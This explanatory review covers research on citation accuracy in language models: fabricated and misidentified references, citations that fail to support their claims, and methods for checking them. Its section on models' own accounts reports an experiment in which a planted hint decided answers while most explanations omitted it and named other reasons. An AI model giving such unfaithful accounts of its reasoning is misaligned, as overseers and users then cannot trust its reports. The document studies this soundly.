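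Unlike a search engine, a language model without documents has no stored records to look up, as *Confabulated references in the age of AI* explains, so it generates a reference as it generates any other text. If it needs a source for the claim that drug D reduces relapse, it is likely to produce a title like "Drug D for the prevention of relapse: a randomized controlled trial", then the surnames of people who publish on relapse, a journal that prints such trials, and a recent year. These details fit together because each is likely given the text before it, but no step checks that a paper with this combination of details exists.

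The same process gives a correct reference for a famous paper because the paper's details appeared together many times in the training text. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in biomedicine, climate science, structural engineering and AI, and checked 69,557 references. The references that proved real were mostly to well-known papers, with a median citation count of about 360 to 1,130 depending on the model, compared with a median of 50 to 100 in those fields. All ten models also did worse when asked for recent papers than for foundational ones.

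Fabrication is more likely on less-studied topics, probably for the same reason. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on three mental disorders. It fabricated 6% of the references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which has the smallest literature of the three. Six reviews are a small sample, but the gap between depression and the other two disorders is large.

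Many bad references are distorted versions of real ones. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on orthopaedic questions and found titles that blended two similar studies and PMIDs that were off by one or a few digits. The PMID is probably the hardest part to get right from memory, because a model can sensibly guess a title or journal from the subject but not the digits of a PMID.

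Readers can't rely on spotting fabricated references by eye. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that fabricated references that were topic-specific, correctly formatted and attributed to real researchers have appeared in published, peer-reviewed papers.

### How an existence check works

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, describe a strict procedure that uses no language model:

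1. Normalise the title by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation.
2. Search for it in several indexes. They used PubMed, Crossref (a large registry of DOIs), OpenAlex (an open catalogue of research) and Google Scholar. OpenAlex turned up 548 real works from outside biomedicine that a medical database might have missed.
3. Score how similar the title is to each result. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both titles, so identical titles score 1. Anything from 0.90 upwards is a candidate, and a person then rules out near-matches to a different paper.
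4. Resolve the identifier, which means opening the PMID or DOI and confirming that it leads to the same paper.
5. Compare the authors, journal and year with the record. Authors must match in order by surname and first initial. A list cut short with "et al." passes, but a correct first author followed by invented co-authors does not.

Someone in a hurry is likely to do only part of step 4 and click the link to see whether it opens, which is a poor test. In a study by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the references it fabricated, and 21 of those DOIs opened a real article on an unrelated subject.

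The similarity threshold in step 3 can affect the results even when the cited paper is real. Suppose a model cites "Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles—a systematic review and meta-analysis" without the subtitle. A human reader would find the paper at once, but the short title scores only about 0.71 against the full one by the character formula. The check would therefore classify the reference as fabricated unless one of the indexes also lists the short form.

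Naser used a different formula with a similar weakness. It gives each reference a score out of 100:

S = 60t + 20a + 20y

Here t is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of distinct words across the two, a is the overlap in authors and y is the agreement in year. With the right authors and year, the shortened title scores about 70. In the headline figures, Naser counts every citation scoring below 80 as hallucinated, including "probable" matches, which scored between 65 and 79. Another model checked 75 of these on the web and classified 71 as real papers. Probable matches made up 58.3% of the hallucinated group. Counting them all as real lowers the overall hallucination rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, and the range across the ten models from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%.

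There is also a bias in the other direction. The rates were 74.1% for recent papers and 55.0% for foundational ones, both well above the overall 41.7%, probably because the total includes prompts in which the models chose from a supplied list of papers and had little to invent. The headline rates are therefore hard to use as estimates, but the comparisons between kinds of request are more informative.

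Naser also concludes that models fabricate references only because users ask for them, based on a control group of 3,030 responses that contained no fabricated references. But the control prompts told the models not to cite anything, so this result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction.

### Twenty-six models without web search

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it in full, with a PMID or DOI. The models came from eight developers, with release dates from March 2023 to May 2026, and none could search the web. They gave 24,518 usable responses:

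| Outcome | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Fabricated: the title matches no indexed paper | 55.4% |
| Partial match: a real title, but no identifier that leads to that paper | 12.0% |
| Verifiable: a real title with an identifier that leads to the paper | 30.9% |
| Declined to answer | 1.7% |

The 95% confidence interval for the fabricated share is 50.2% to 60.5%. Some partial matches were obviously misidentified references. For example, one model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and the heart but the PMID of an orthodontics paper.

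Even the verifiable references often contained errors. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically the model named the first author correctly and invented the rest, probably because running text refers to a paper as "Smith et al.", so the first author's name appears next to the topic far more often than the co-authors' names. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field.

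Models that name real papers equally often can still differ greatly in how well they describe them:

| Model | Verifiable, share of all responses | Authors correct, share of verifiable references | Correct in every field, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct references among the 26 models. Its lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance, since with 69 passages the confidence intervals overlap widely (41.8–66.9% and 39.4–57.2%).

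For traceability, the first column matters most. A reader who has the right title and a working PMID will reach the paper even if half the listed co-authors are made up, so Sonnet 4.5's references are about as traceable as those of Opus 4.6. Wrong names still misassign credit and will mislead anyone who searches by author. But the 14.9% figure understates how often a reader could reach a real source. The more relevant figure is 30.9%, or 42.9% if the reader searches by title when the identifier fails.

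The 55.4% average is also a poor guide to any particular model. The set included several small models that few people would choose for a medical review, such as Ministral 3B, which fabricated 98.4% of its references and produced no verifiable ones. For each developer, the smallest model tested had the fewest verifiable references. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their references and got every field right in 31.8%. Newer models may do better.

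The test may overstate fabrication in ordinary use for two reasons. First, 50 of the 69 removed references were themselves fabrications that had appeared in print. A model could still succeed on those passages, because the scoring accepted any real paper, but real sources for them may be hard to find. Second, the title threshold may have misclassified some altered references to real papers as fabrications, as with the missing subtitle, although Topaz and colleagues argue that their search picks up such cases.

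At least in this test, the models invented new references and hardly ever repeated the published fabrications. The titles they generated had an average similarity of 0.34 to the originals, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases.

Two models often declined to answer, on the grounds that they could not supply reliable details. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 52.1% of its responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14.9%. Because it declined so often, Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of any model, at 10.2% of all responses. Among the references it gave, 21.3% were fabricated, compared with about 13% for Sonnet 4.5, which seldom declined. Anyone comparing fabrication rates should therefore check whether they are percentages of all responses or only of the references given. Declining is still the right response when a model has no source, since a gap in a reference list is much easier to deal with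 than a fake entry.

### With web search, wrong identifiers replace invented papers

Early tests of chatbots found many invented papers. Walters and Wilder (2023) had two models write short reviews on 42 topics. According to Linardon and colleagues, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references in that test and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) gave models the inclusion criteria of 11 systematic reviews about shoulder tendons and asked for matching studies. They counted a reference as hallucinated if two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so a badly garbled reference to a real paper would also count. By that rule, 39.6% of GPT-3.5's references were hallucinated, 28.6% of GPT-4's and 91.4% of those from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. In June 2025, GPT-4o fabricated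 19.9% of its references in the mental health reviews, and 45.4% of its real references contained some error, most often in the DOI.

In February and March 2026, five medical students each put 70 questions based on orthopaedic guidelines to ChatGPT-5, which could search but may not always have done so. Each student then checked the references in the answers they received against PubMed. Of 2,736 references, Bernstein and colleagues classed 7.13% as fabricated, while 37.28% had a wrong PMID and 49.34% were correct in all seven details. Of the 350 answers, 28 had a fully correct reference list.

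The 7.13% is not directly comparable with the 55.4% in the 26-model test, and web search is only part of the reason. The students recorded a wrong title for 30.70% of the references but treated most of these as real papers with errors. A strict title threshold would have classed some of them as fabricated. However, the students also counted real works missing from PubMed as hallucinations. Only one student graded each answer, and nobody checked the grades.

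ChatGPT-5 could search the web throughout, but the investigators did not control or record when it did. Errors clustered in some answers more than chance would predict. The typical answer had eight references. If each reference independently had a 49.34% chance of being correct, all eight would be correct about 0.4% of the time, yet 8% of answers had no errors. At least a quarter of the answers had no wrong PMIDs, while at least half had three or more. ChatGPT-5 may have searched for some answers and written others from memory, though well-known topics could produce the same pattern.

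Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a cardiology preprint by Shin and colleagues, which provides the clearest evidence about systems with search. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 270 narrative reviews with web search on, and the researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. Reviews averaged about 30 references, so a reader could expect three or four with problems in a review from GPT-5.5 and about nine in one from Claude or Gemini.

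Fabricated references made up only 0.6% of the errors, or between 5 and 15 of the 8,050 references. In 77% of the errors, the PMID was valid but belonged to a different article. Shin and colleagues call these misattributions, but "misidentified references" is more precise. Yesil Science describes them as real papers cited for claims that do not appear in them. That is a different fault, because a reference can have the wrong PMID and still name a paper that supports the claim.

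A model that has just found a paper can still give the wrong PMID for it. The error rates alone do not establish why, but a plausible explanation is that the model finds the paper on a publisher's site or in a news article, where no PMID appears, and then fills in the number from memory. The title and authors would be correct because they are in the model's input, but the PMID would be a guess.

If that is the cause, a program should copy the identifier from the database record and keep it attached to the paper, as SCEPTER does, so that the model never has to write it. Topaz and colleagues make a similar recommendation about authors, arguing that retrieval should supply the full record instead of leaving the model to complete it.

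The shift from fabricated to misidentified references therefore seems to come more from search than from better memory. About 24% of GPT-5.5's responses failed to give a real paper with a working identifier in the test without search, while 11.5% of its references had problems in the test with search. Search doesn't explain all of this improvement, because choosing one's own sources is easier than filling someone else's gap. But the 2026 models still fabricated about a third of their references when working from memory, so fabrication remains a risk when a user turns search off or the system silently skips it.

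Search may also weaken the effect of topic. Yesil Science found that the error rate did not differ significantly with the amount published on a subject, but the P value was 0.052, just above the usual threshold, so a real difference remains quite possible. Its conclusion that popular subjects are just as prone to errors as niche ones therefore overstates the result.

### A specialised medical tool

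A tool built for medical questions might be expected to cite better than a general chatbot, and there is some evidence that one does. Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, asked five systems ten questions that parents have about surgery for a common birth defect of the penis. One of the five was OpenEvidence, a specialised medical AI. Two reviewers looked up every citation:

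| System | Citations | Verifiable | Fabricated | Unspecific mention of a guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 3 | 0 | 34 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 4 | 13 | 20 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 5 | 5 | 21 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The few remaining citations were partially verifiable or contained no actual reference.

OpenEvidence's perfect score is impressive, but it covers only 47 citations, so the true rate of bad references could still be around 6%. The test also dates from April 2025 and used the free version of each system, so it is weak evidence about today's general-purpose models.

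Like OpenEvidence, Gemini fabricated no citations, but mostly because it named guidelines without enough detail for anyone to look them up. Only three of its 40 citations were fully verifiable, making it far less traceable than OpenEvidence. This difference is another reason to report how many references a reader can follow.

OpenEvidence gave the best references of the systems compared, and they were correct, but its advice contained the most serious mistakes. Eight clinicians reviewed the answers for safety, and five of their nine most serious warnings concerned OpenEvidence, while none concerned Gemini. Experts and parents also ranked OpenEvidence last and Gemini first. Kang and colleagues point out that evasive answers can avoid safety warnings while giving parents little guidance, but the experts and parents evidently did not find Gemini's answers empty.

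### Catching and repairing the errors

One way to screen references without a database is to ask several models the same question and see which references recur. In the audit by Naser, 16.5% of titles cited by only one model were real, compared with 87.4% of those cited by two models and 95.6% of those cited by three or more. When a single model was asked the same question three times, 28.6% of references that appeared in one run were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two. These results fit the account of how models invent references. An invented paper could have countless plausible titles, so two models will rarely invent the same one, but they will often cite the same famous real paper.

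The figures may be inflated if they include the prompts that supplied a list of papers, because some of the agreement would then come from the list. Agreement between models is also a bad filter for evidence synthesis in particular, because it favours papers that appear often in every model's training text. It would discard a small trial that only one model correctly recalled.

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference. Fabricated references tend to have fewer authors and include "et al." less often (5%, compared with 22% of real ones). Given one real and one fabricated reference from a model not included in its training data, the classifier scores the fabricated one as more suspicious about 83% of the time. This fell to 67% for one model. There seems to be little need for either method when a database is available. Looking up a reference took a median of 1.2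 seconds in the same audit, so a list of 100 would take about two minutes.

Shin and colleagues tested an automated check that uses Chain-of-Verification, in which a language model writes questions about a piece of text and answers them separately before giving a verdict. Yesil Science reports that the test set contained 270 references, of which experts had judged 62 to have problems. The check caught 60 of the 62, including every fabricated and every misidentified reference. Its specificity was 98.6%, which implies about three false alarms among the 208 sound references. With only 62 problematic references in the sample, the true detection rate could be as low as 89%. On 1,000 references from GPT-5.5, a check with the reported accuracy would miss about four of 115 bad references and wrongly flag about 12 good ones, leaving a manageable amount of work for a person.

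Finding most of these errors should not require a language model. A program can look up the PMID and compare the title in the record with the title in the reference, which will catch an orthodontics paper listed as a heart study. A language model is more useful for borderline cases, such as shortened titles or a preprint that later appeared under another name. *CITECHECK* (2026) combines the two approaches by retrieving candidate records and then having a model compare them with the reference. It classified 88.9% of references correctly on a physics test set, 5.7 percentage points better than the best general model asked to judge validity directly. Because it still got about one in nine wrong, its results are better used to choose which references to check than to delete references automatically.

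Some systems also replace the bad references they find. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* (Shi et al.) compared six AI systems that write complete medical research papers, using three tasks based on US health survey data. The systems hallucinated between 2.9% and 36.8% of their references. (A public reviewer of the preprint recalculated the lowest figure as two out of 49, or 4.1%.) Adding a step to check references and repair faulty ones raised the best system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9. A single language model acting as judge had ranked this system last, while the fuller scoring, which penalised bad references heavily, ranked it first.

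The same reviewer objects that the replacements only had to exist in Crossref or PubMed, and that nobody checked whether they were relevant to the claims. This is a serious weakness, because a fabricated reference at least gives the reader a reason to suspect that the claim has no source. If a program replaces it with a real paper on the same topic, the reader loses that reason, even though the claim hasn't changed.

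A safer repair would treat the two kinds of error differently. When a reference is misidentified, the title usually makes the intended paper clear, so a program can look up the correct identifier and replace the wrong one. When a reference is fabricated, there is no paper to find, so the program should delete the reference and mark the claim as unsourced. Someone can then check whether any study supports the claim.

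## Whether the cited source supports the claim

A reviewer can confirm that a PMID matches a title without knowing what the paper found. To tell whether the paper supports the claim, the reviewer has to compare the two texts, and in medicine the answer often depends on a detail such as the patients' age or the word "may". Models with search tools now usually find real sources, so citations that don't support their claims have become a bigger problem than invented papers.

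### How a real source fails a claim

An AI-written review of cross-education provides several examples. Cross-education is the gain in strength in an untrained arm or leg after a person exercises the opposite one. In April 2025, Morrone, Hortobágyi and colleagues (2025), in *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a scoping review, which maps existing research on a topic. They used the model's Deep Research mode, which searches the web before writing. Four specialists then annotated the review without seeing each other's comments.

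Sometimes the cited source studies different patients from those in the claim, or measures something else. The hypothetical claim about drug D failed in this way because it relied on a trial in severe disease. Gemini made a similar mistake when it discussed the role of the V-wave, an electrical measure of the drive from the brain to a muscle, in cross-education. Most of the studies it relied on had not examined cross-education.

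A claim can also be stronger than its source. One Gemini response listed requirements for planning cross-education studies and cited a very small case series, which cannot establish general requirements. Other Gemini output presented inconsistent findings as settled. The smallest version of this error, such as changing "may reduce relapse" to "reduces relapse", is probably the easiest to overlook.

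A third fault is citing a secondary source for a primary finding. Gemini credited findings on how the two halves of the brain inhibit each other to a 2024 meta-analysis instead of the 2011 experiment that the specialists considered the original source. The claim may be true, and the meta-analysis may well state it, but a reader who wants to know how many people took part in the experiment has to follow another reference.

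Morrone and colleagues blame paywalls for much of this. Of the review's 62 citations, 52 led to open-access copies, and the specialists found that many older papers from subscription journals were missing. But paywalls can't be the whole explanation, because their own reference list includes a PubMed Central number for the 2011 experiment, which means a free copy exists.

Errors are harder to detect when a model reads the abstract instead of the full paper. Suppose the abstract of the drug D trial reports a 30% reduction in relapse, and only the full text explains that the reduction occurred in patients with severe disease. A model given the abstract can reproduce it accurately and still mislead readers, and a checker who reads only the abstract will approve the claim. Using the wrong version of a paper has a similar effect. Gemini relied on an uncorrected draft of a 2018 meta-analysis although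 the final version was free to read.

Finally, the source may contradict the claim. One study concluded that tonsil size is not a risk factor for misaligned teeth. A report that cited it as evidence that enlarged tonsils cause misalignment would contradict its finding. This is the most alarming fault, but it is rare. Much more often, the source is on roughly the right topic but does not contain the claim.

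The critique gives useful examples but no error rate, because Morrone and colleagues did not count how many of the 62 citations failed. They were also both investigators and judges, and some of the papers they wanted cited were their own. One specialist wrote that checking every reference would take "hours and hours" of human time. Morrone and colleagues also asked whether correcting the review would take longer than writing one from scratch.

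### SourceCheckup

Reading every cited source is slow, so researchers who want an error rate usually have a language model do most of it. SourceCheckup, an early large test of this kind in medicine, consists of a series of automated steps. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, describe them in a preprint:

1. GPT-4 writes a question from a medical web page, such as a Mayo Clinic fact sheet.
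2. The model under test answers it and lists links to its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into statements that can each be checked alone. A sentence giving one percentage for men and another for women becomes two statements.
4. A program downloads the text of every linked page.
5. GPT-4 compares each statement with each page, so an answer with five statements and three sources needs 15 comparisons.

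A statement passes if at least one page supports it, even if the model attached the wrong link to the statement. This test is lenient, but the measure for whole answers is strict because a single unsupported statement makes the answer fail.

The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of the answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

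Those two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements cluster in particular answers. In a sample from the preprint, 72 answers contained 330 statements, an average of 4.6 each. If GPT-4o's answers were about that long and each statement had an independent 70% chance of being supported, only about 20% of answers would be fully supported (0.7^4.6). More than half were, so a reader who finds one unsupported statement in an answer has good reason to check the rest.

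The results depend on GPT-4's verdicts. In the preprint, these matched the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs, which was higher than the doctors' average agreement with one another. That is accurate enough to show that the problem was large, but not to rank two models whose scores differ by only a few points.

All of these models are now out of date, and they cited web pages more often than research papers. The figures mainly show how medical chatbots performed in 2024.

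### Expert judgements in the TREC track

*Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, reports on an evaluation of systems that write biomedical answers with citations. It was part of TREC, a long-running series organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which research teams attempt the same task on the same data. The fifteen teams' systems could cite only from a fixed set of about 26.8 million PubMed abstracts, which makes this test much closer to evidence synthesis than SourceCheckup is.

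In the main task, systems answered 30 questions that members of the public had sent to the National Library of Medicine. Answers could run to 250 words, with up to three citations per sentence. Experts completed their assessment of 17 runs, a run being one system's full set of answers. Here are five of them, in per cent:

| Run | Acceptable answers | Sentences with a supporting citation | Citations that support | Citations that contradict |
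|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam, Llama 8B | 100 | 73.8 | 92.4 | 3.5 |
| UAmsterdam, Llama 70B | 100 | 87.6 | 79.0 | 2.0 |
| hltcoe-rerank, GPT-5 | 100 | 74.7 | 70.0 | 5.1 |
| Organisers' baseline | 86.7 | 38.4 | 45.0 | 6.5 |
| uniud, Llama 8B, semantic search | 93.3 | 30.8 | 22.6 | 3.2 |

Model names come from the labels teams gave their runs. Across the 17 runs, the share of citations that supported their sentence ranged from 22.6% to 92.4%, with a median of 69.1%.

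The system in the last row also gave good answers with poor citations. Experts found 93.3% of its answers acceptable, but more than three quarters of its citations did not support the sentences they were attached to.

The top and bottom rows both come from Llama models with eight billion parameters, so the rest of the system seems to matter at least as much as the model. The uniud team's other runs support this. With the same model, keyword search raised the share of supporting citations from 22.6% to 29.4%, and reordering the search results by relevance raised it to 35.9%. The larger UAmsterdam model had a lower share of supporting citations than the smaller one but provided a supporting citation for more of its sentences. Which is better depends on whether a reader minds a missing citation more than one that doesn't support the claim.

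Between 1.1% and 6.5% of citations contradicted the sentences they were attached to. An answer may cite a dissenting study on purpose, so not all of these citations are mistakes, but they can mislead a reader who trusts the reference list if the system doesn't mark them as contradicting.

In a separate task, systems had to find evidence for and against sentences that already had supporting citations. Experts labelled 244 abstracts as supporting, partially supporting, contradicting, neutral or irrelevant. For the best systems, 68.3% of the abstracts offered as supporting did support the sentence at least partially. For contradicting abstracts, the best precision was 8.33%, achieved by the organisers' simple baseline.

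That figure is very low, but the task was harder than it sounds. The sentences came from answers that experts had already curated, so many may have had no contradicting abstract to find. The published formula gives such a sentence zero recall even if the system makes no mistake. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that no contrary evidence exists when a system finds none.

The experts checked citations against abstracts only, so they would have marked a citation as unsupported if the evidence appeared only in the full text, and passed one whose crucial qualification appeared only there. Gupta and colleagues also ran an automated judge on the same 17 runs, and in every run it rated a higher share of citations as supporting than the experts did. For the baseline, its figure was 77.8% and the experts' was 45.0%. Other automated judges may err differently, but error rates based on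 an automated judge need some caution.

### CITETRACE

The largest recent test covers chatbots that search the open web. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, built a dataset called CITETRACE from 11,200 questions posted on 28 Stack Exchange forums. They put every question to ten models from five companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini compare each page with the text that cited it. This gave 761,495 usable pairs:

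| Label | Relation between the answer and the source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source contains the claim | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The claim is more certain or more general than the source | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The source concludes the opposite | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The source has related content, but the claim belongs to a different context | 6.1% |
| Fabricated | The claim is not in the source | 24.5% |

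"Fabricated" here describes the claim. The source is real, so these are unsupported citations and not fabricated references.

Seo and colleagues report a failure rate of 30.6%, which combines the last two rows. They exclude amplified and contradicted claims because the source does contain those claims in some form. This exclusion is hard to defend for medical use, because a claim that reverses a trial's result is worse than one the trial never addressed. Counting every label except "supported" as a failure gives a rate of 38.8%.

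Comparisons between companies are less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests, because the team extracted the citing text differently for different companies. Citations failed 12.9% of the time for Anthropic's models, 28.2% for Perplexity's, 31.9% for Google's, 41.6% for xAI's and 43.8% for OpenAI's. Anthropic and Google return the text that belongs to each citation. For the other three, the team took a window of two sentences around each citation marker. If the second sentence relies on another source, the judge may fail a valid citation. This could explain some of the higher failure rates for OpenAI and xAI.

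Comparing models from the same company avoids this problem. Larger models did not cite much better than smaller ones. The failure rate was 13.1% of citations for Claude Sonnet and 12.3% for the smaller Claude Haiku. For Perplexity, 18.0% of citations failed with its reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, compared with 34.1% for its standard model. For xAI, reasoning did not lower the failure rate, which was 42.6% with it and 40.5% without.

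The more citations an answer contains, the more likely it is that at least one fails. Claude Sonnet averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers had at least one failure. If failures were independent, its failure rate per citation would have produced at least one in about 83% of answers, so here too the failures are concentrated in a subset of answers.

CITETRACE only partly tests medical citations, since medical pages received 13.5% of the citations and research papers 8.8%. The team could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited addresses, and PDFs were among the common failures, which probably excluded some journal articles. However, the type of question explained almost none of the variation in how well the citations matched their sources, which is some reason to think medical answers would not do much better.

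### Comparing the error rates

Three figures from these tests look as if they agree:

| Test | What fails | Judge | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SourceCheckup, GPT-4o with search | A statement that none of the answer's sources supports | Language model | About 30% |
| TREC BioGen, median run | A citation whose abstract does not support the sentence | Experts | 30.9% |
| CITETRACE, ten models | A citation whose page does not contain the claim, or not in that context | Language model | 30.6% |

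The agreement is largely a coincidence, because SourceCheckup counts statements and the other tests count citations. A statement with one citation that supports it and two that don't would pass in SourceCheckup but add two failures in the other tests. The tests also use different kinds of sources, so these figures can't show whether models have improved since 2024.

They do show that newer models with search still attach many citations that don't support the claim. Human authors do better on the closest available measure. Major errors occur in 8.0% of quotations in medical journals, although those authors were writing papers, not answering questions from the public. The best TREC run scored 92.4%, which is close to the human result. Its developers used a small model, so careful engineering seems able to achieve a low error rate.

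The two tests that counted contradictions separately found few of them. Most failed citations lead to a page that does not contain the claim. Noticing that a claim is absent takes less expertise than noticing that a result has been overstated, but it still requires access to the source. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that people looking for health information may lack database access, time or the relevant knowledge, and that checking is an extra task once they already have a convenient answer.

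### Whether the model used the source

A source can support a claim without having influenced what the model wrote. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" from memory, and then cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document. The model might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", in which case the document doesn't support the answer either. They call both cases post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the document was in the model's input, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

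The researchers tested whether a model chooses its citations by matching words. Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents with citations, answered general-knowledge questions using five retrieved passages for each. The researchers then took short phrases that it had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents, and ran the question again. A bare phrase at the end of a document is not evidence, so a model that cites the document for that phrase is probably matching words.

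When the phrase was in a randomly chosen document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents the model had rated relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These rates cover only cases where the model repeated the original statement, which it did 63% to 70% of the time.

The paper's abstract overstates the result by describing the 57% as a share of citations. The figure is the rate at which a planted phrase misled the model under one condition, and nobody knows how it translates to ordinary answers. A relevant document may also contain real support for the statement, which would make citing it reasonable. The 12% rate for random documents is clearer evidence, though much lower. Wallat and colleagues tested one model, in compressed form, and acknowledge that their evidence is limited.

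Word matching would also explain some of the unsupported citations in other tests. A model that picks sources by shared words will often choose a page that is on the right topic but never makes the claim, which is the most common failure in CITETRACE. On one of CITETRACE's medical questions, about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, with no failures, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs, and those citations failed 80% to 100% of the time. If most of those pages did not contain the claims, the models that cited them probably got the claims from somewhere else, perhaps from training.

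### Removing and altering passages

A more direct test is to remove a passage and see whether the model still produces the claim. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general method and distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to write it. An auditor trying to explain an error needs the second kind. If a model misreads a trial and reports the wrong result, a search for support will find nothing, but a search for causes should find the misread sentence.

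ContextCite removes random sets of sentences from the model's input. After each removal it records the probability p that the model would write the original statement. It then fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and d is the number of sentences. The weight wᵢ measures how much sentence i contributed. The left side is the log-odds, which the method uses because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1.

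Suppose a model writes that drug D reduces relapse with probability 0.90 when the trial's key sentence is present and 0.30 when it is missing. The log-odds fall from 2.2 to −0.8, so the sentence has a weight of about 3. If the model's training data already covered the drug, the probability might fall only to 0.88. The weight would then be about 0.2, and the trial would have had almost no influence on the output, however well it supports the claim.

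If two passages report the same result, removing one sentence at a time changes little, and a tester might conclude that neither passage mattered. Removing random sets of sentences sometimes takes out both, and the fitted equation then divides the weight between them. Random removal can also take fewer trials, because usually only a few sentences matter and the fitting procedure sets most weights to zero. In one example, 32 removals were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

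The method requires the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, so someone who has only a chatbot's finished report cannot use it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used Llama 3, a published model for which researchers can compute these probabilities.

The simpler test is to alter a passage in the source, which doesn't require probabilities. If a tester changes "30%" to "12%" in the trial's text and a new report generated from the altered text still gives 30%, the number came from somewhere else. Testers have to keep the altered text away from real users.

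### Models' own accounts of what they relied on

A model's citation is partly an account of where a statement came from, and tests of medical reasoning give reason to doubt such accounts. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 multiple-choice questions of the kind used in US medical licensing exams. The models had to explain each answer in up to five steps and quote the words in the question that each step relied on. Quoting the patient's description in this way resembles citing a source.

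The researchers then blanked out the text behind one step at a time and asked the model again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. They call this figure a lower bound because a case description often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and the model can reach it without one of them. A doctor might also give the same diagnosis with one symptom missing, so the result does not prove that the explanations were false.

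Removing a step also corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, which Afolabi and colleagues take as a further sign that the steps did not drive the answers. This evidence is weak because each model got only 8 to 14 questions wrong at the start, and its confidence in those answers was probably lower, so any disturbance was more likely to change them. Only ChatGPT-5 showed a difference clearly larger than chance would explain.

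Their other experiment is more convincing. They added a hint to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. The hint had plainly determined many of the answers, but the explanations gave the patient's symptoms as the reason. The experiment did not involve citations to papers, but models could also leave out a decisive influence when they cite papers.

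### When source use matters

If the cited source supports the claim, many readers can reasonably ignore whether the model used that source to write it. People often write down something they already know and look up a reference afterwards. A doctor confirming a standard dose needs a sound source that gives that dose, regardless of whether the model found the number or the source first.

Whether a claim comes from the cited paper or from the model's memory starts to matter when the evidence changes, because the model will keep making a claim from memory after the paper is corrected or retracted. If an editor removes a retracted trial from the system's library, the system may even cite another paper for the same claim. Anyone who maintains a review over several years therefore needs to know which claims depend on their cited sources.

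How far an auditor can generalise from a sample also depends on whether the model uses its sources throughout. If it does, and 20 checked citations all support their claims, the other 180 probably do too. A model that relies on its training instead will do well on famous findings, where its training agrees with the literature, and badly on recent or obscure ones, so the auditor would need to sample those separately.

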